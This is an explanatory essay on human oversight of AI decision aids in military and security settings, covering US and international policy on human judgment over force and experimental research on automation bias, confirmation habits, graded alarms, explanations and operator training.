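The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a congressional research report quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). This phrase does not define what is appropriate, set a minimum time for a decision, or require a second sensor or a second person. A Patriot operator who confirmed a wrong track in semi-automatic mode made the decision to fire, but people could reasonably disagree about whether that was an appropriate level of judgment.

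On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, but the revision was still under way later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper report based on the Washington Post.

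Under the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, governments should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision does not mention the opposite error of rejecting a machine that is right. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

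A draft United Nations agreement on autonomous weapons required a person to check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. American and Russian diplomats removed this provision in early September 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relays reporting from the Washington Post. The text was still a draft, and countries planned to meet again in November.

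Official guidance may have little effect if nobody checks whether people follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of 10 officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project, that the US Government Accountability Office reported on in October 2026. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The survey cannot show how common these gaps are, because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the 10 were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the Pentagon would have trouble finding out how often operators accept wrong alerts or reject correct ones.

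Civilian agencies have similar rules. The US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests and searches. A recent revision lets its chief AI officer waive the department's AI prohibitions where the law allows, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Even without a waiver, an officer who glances at a photograph before agreeing with the software has arguably not relied "solely" on its output, and so has not broken the rule.

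### Confirmation by habit

If the right answer to a confirmation request is almost always "yes", people can learn to give it without thinking. This is a form of habituation, in which people respond less strongly to something that keeps recurring. If an operator confirms 50 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will see a wrong one about every 20 working days, after correctly pressing "confirm" hundreds of times.

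Computer-security researchers have studied this problem with the warnings that appear before someone opens a suspicious website or file. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they repeatedly viewed these warnings. Activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance varied held people's attention better. Lower brain activity does not by itself show that people made worse decisions, since the brain may need less effort to process a familiar image.

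Behavioural data show that people do not ignore all warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They continued past 33% of the warnings about invalid security certificates in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, so Chrome users probably saw more repeat warnings, but the two designs also differed in other ways. Many certificate warnings come from badly configured but harmless sites, so continuing was often the right decision.

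Adding more warnings may not help. In a 2024 study, Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering feature, and suspended drivers from using the feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues considered the effect of these changes unclear, and regulators opened a new investigation within months.

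An extra step may work better if the operator has to look at the evidence to complete it. For example, a ship's crew might have to enter a contact's last two altitudes before firing. On the Vincennes, this could have sent someone to a console that showed the airliner climbing, although anyone who misread it would have entered the wrong altitudes. Another approach is to insert tests so that "no" is the right answer more often, as airports do with fake images of bombs in baggage scans.

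### Answering before seeing the advice

To judge whether a remedy works, researchers need to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Romeo and Conti found that the experiments they reviewed most often measured automation bias by counting how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. A remedy can reduce that count and still increase the overall error rate. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and people follow 40% of its wrong advice and reject 5% of its right advice. Their overall error rate is 8.5%. If a remedy cuts the 40% to 20% but raises the 5% to 10%, the overall error rate rises to 11%.

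In one of the more successful experiments, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to substitute ingredients in meals and tested three ways of making them think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion, another had to request it, and a third had to wait for it. When the AI was wrong, these groups followed it less often than people who immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. When the AI was right, performance was about the same across the designs.

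The more effective designs took more mental effort, so people liked them less. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped people who don't. The extra effort could be a problem in an operations room, where staff may look for ways around a step they find tiring.

In another pair of experiments that Romeo and Conti describe, 240 people judged whether defendants were guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own opinion were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's answer first improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy, but also increased the harm from wrong advice. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own judgement when the AI disagreed, and could trust it too much when it agreed.

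Answering before seeing the machine's recommendation therefore makes people less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but may also make them less likely to correct their own mistakes when it is right. Three other studies in the review, including one with 124 police officers, found little sign of automation bias, but their participants tended to accept recommendations that fitted what they already believed. The radar operator already thinks the contact is the mail plane, so asking her to record that opinion would add little and might make her more committed to it.

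She might benefit more from a question that makes her reconsider, such as what the display would show if the contact were not the mail plane. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two similar tools. "Reflection machines" prompt operators to examine their reasons, and "defeaters" give them grounds to doubt a conclusion. Both are meant mainly for people who defer too much to a machine, but the same questions could be put to someone who defers too little.

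All of these methods take time. Cao and colleagues tested 40 people and found that a short deadline for the final decision increased the AI's influence, while a longer look at the problem beforehand made people trust their own judgement more.

### Graded alarms and raw data

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable a threat is instead of only whether the evidence has passed a cut-off. At the neutral setting, 9% of the example detector's alerts are true. Suppose the display divides those alerts into "strong" ones, which would also pass the strict setting, and "weak" ones, which would not.

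| Alert | Number per 100,000 aircraft | True alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 194 | 94 | 48.5% |
| Weak | 904 | 5 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,098 | 99 | 9% |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false response, the operator should respond to strong alerts but not to weak ones unless she has other evidence. This policy would cause about 220 units of harm, from 100 false responses and six missed threats (five with weak alerts and one with no alert). Responding to every alert would cause 1,019 units, from 999 false responses and the one threat without an alert. A simple alarm at the strict setting would cause the same harm as the graded alarm under this policy, but the graded alarm also lets an operator with spare time or a suspicion of her own check the weak alerts and perhaps find some of the five threats among them.

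Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms with people who had to follow a moving target while monitoring a set of numbers. The alarm used colours or spoken phrases to indicate how likely a problem was. Graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

However, the stated likelihood has to fit the situation. The 48.5% assumes that 1 aircraft in 1,000 is a threat. If the true figure on the mail-plane route is 1 in 10,000, a strong alert there has only about a 9% chance of being true. A display that showed "50% likely" would be wrong, and the operator would have good reason to discount it.

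Giving operators the underlying data lets them judge for themselves, as SAC's controllers did when they compared NORAD's missile counts with satellite data. But people may not use such data, and using it may not help them. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates using an AI dashboard. People who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality did more checking than those who saw a single overall score, but their decisions were no better.

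Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for raw data because the machine selects what they contain. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 92 radiologists that tested heatmaps, which highlight the areas of a mammogram that influenced the AI. Heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they tended to make radiologists find disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. In a study of 41 people who screened chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation significantly improved how well they spotted wrong recommendations.

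In experiments with 731 people solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce overreliance, but only under certain conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This is consistent with an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to verify.

### Accountability and training

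In the job-candidate experiment, emphasising people's responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. Romeo and Conti conclude from this that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but one experiment with 93 people is too little evidence for that. Their review covers only work published since 2015, so it leaves out Skitka's experiment from 2000, in which holding students accountable for particular results, such as accuracy, reduced errors. With a specific goal, the students may have known better what to do differently than they would have with a general reminder of responsibility.

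Telling people that the AI could make mistakes increased checking in the job-candidate experiment, but giving the radiologists positive or negative information about AI did not significantly change their diagnoses. The two experiments measured different things, and people can check more without making better decisions. The results provide limited support for the awareness duty in the EU's Article 14.

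Experiencing a machine's failures may affect people more than reading about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those whose training included rare failures of the aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. With so few participants, the study provides much weaker evidence on whether such training leads people to follow fewer wrong diagnoses.

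Seeing failures can also make people trust a machine too little, as it did with Dzindolet's students. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment with 116 people, those who saw an AI system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they underestimated what the system could do. To try to avoid this, trainers could stage failures and also tell trainees how rare they are in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that people adjusted better to a combat-identification aid when they knew how reliable it was. Feedback about trust itself did not help in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles.

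Knowing the subject may protect people from wrong AI advice better than knowing how the AI works. In a loan-evaluation experiment with 40 students, those who received information about lending relied less on wrong AI predictions. In an experiment with 210 nurses and doctors, those trained in wound care were also less likely to accept wrong advice about wounds, but the training was not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways.

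Training should include the machine's misses as well as its false alarms. In a series of experiments on finding objects in images, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing an AI's error when it had missed a target than when it had marked something harmless. Trainees who practise only on false alarms learn to question alerts, but get no practice at checking for threats when there is no alert.
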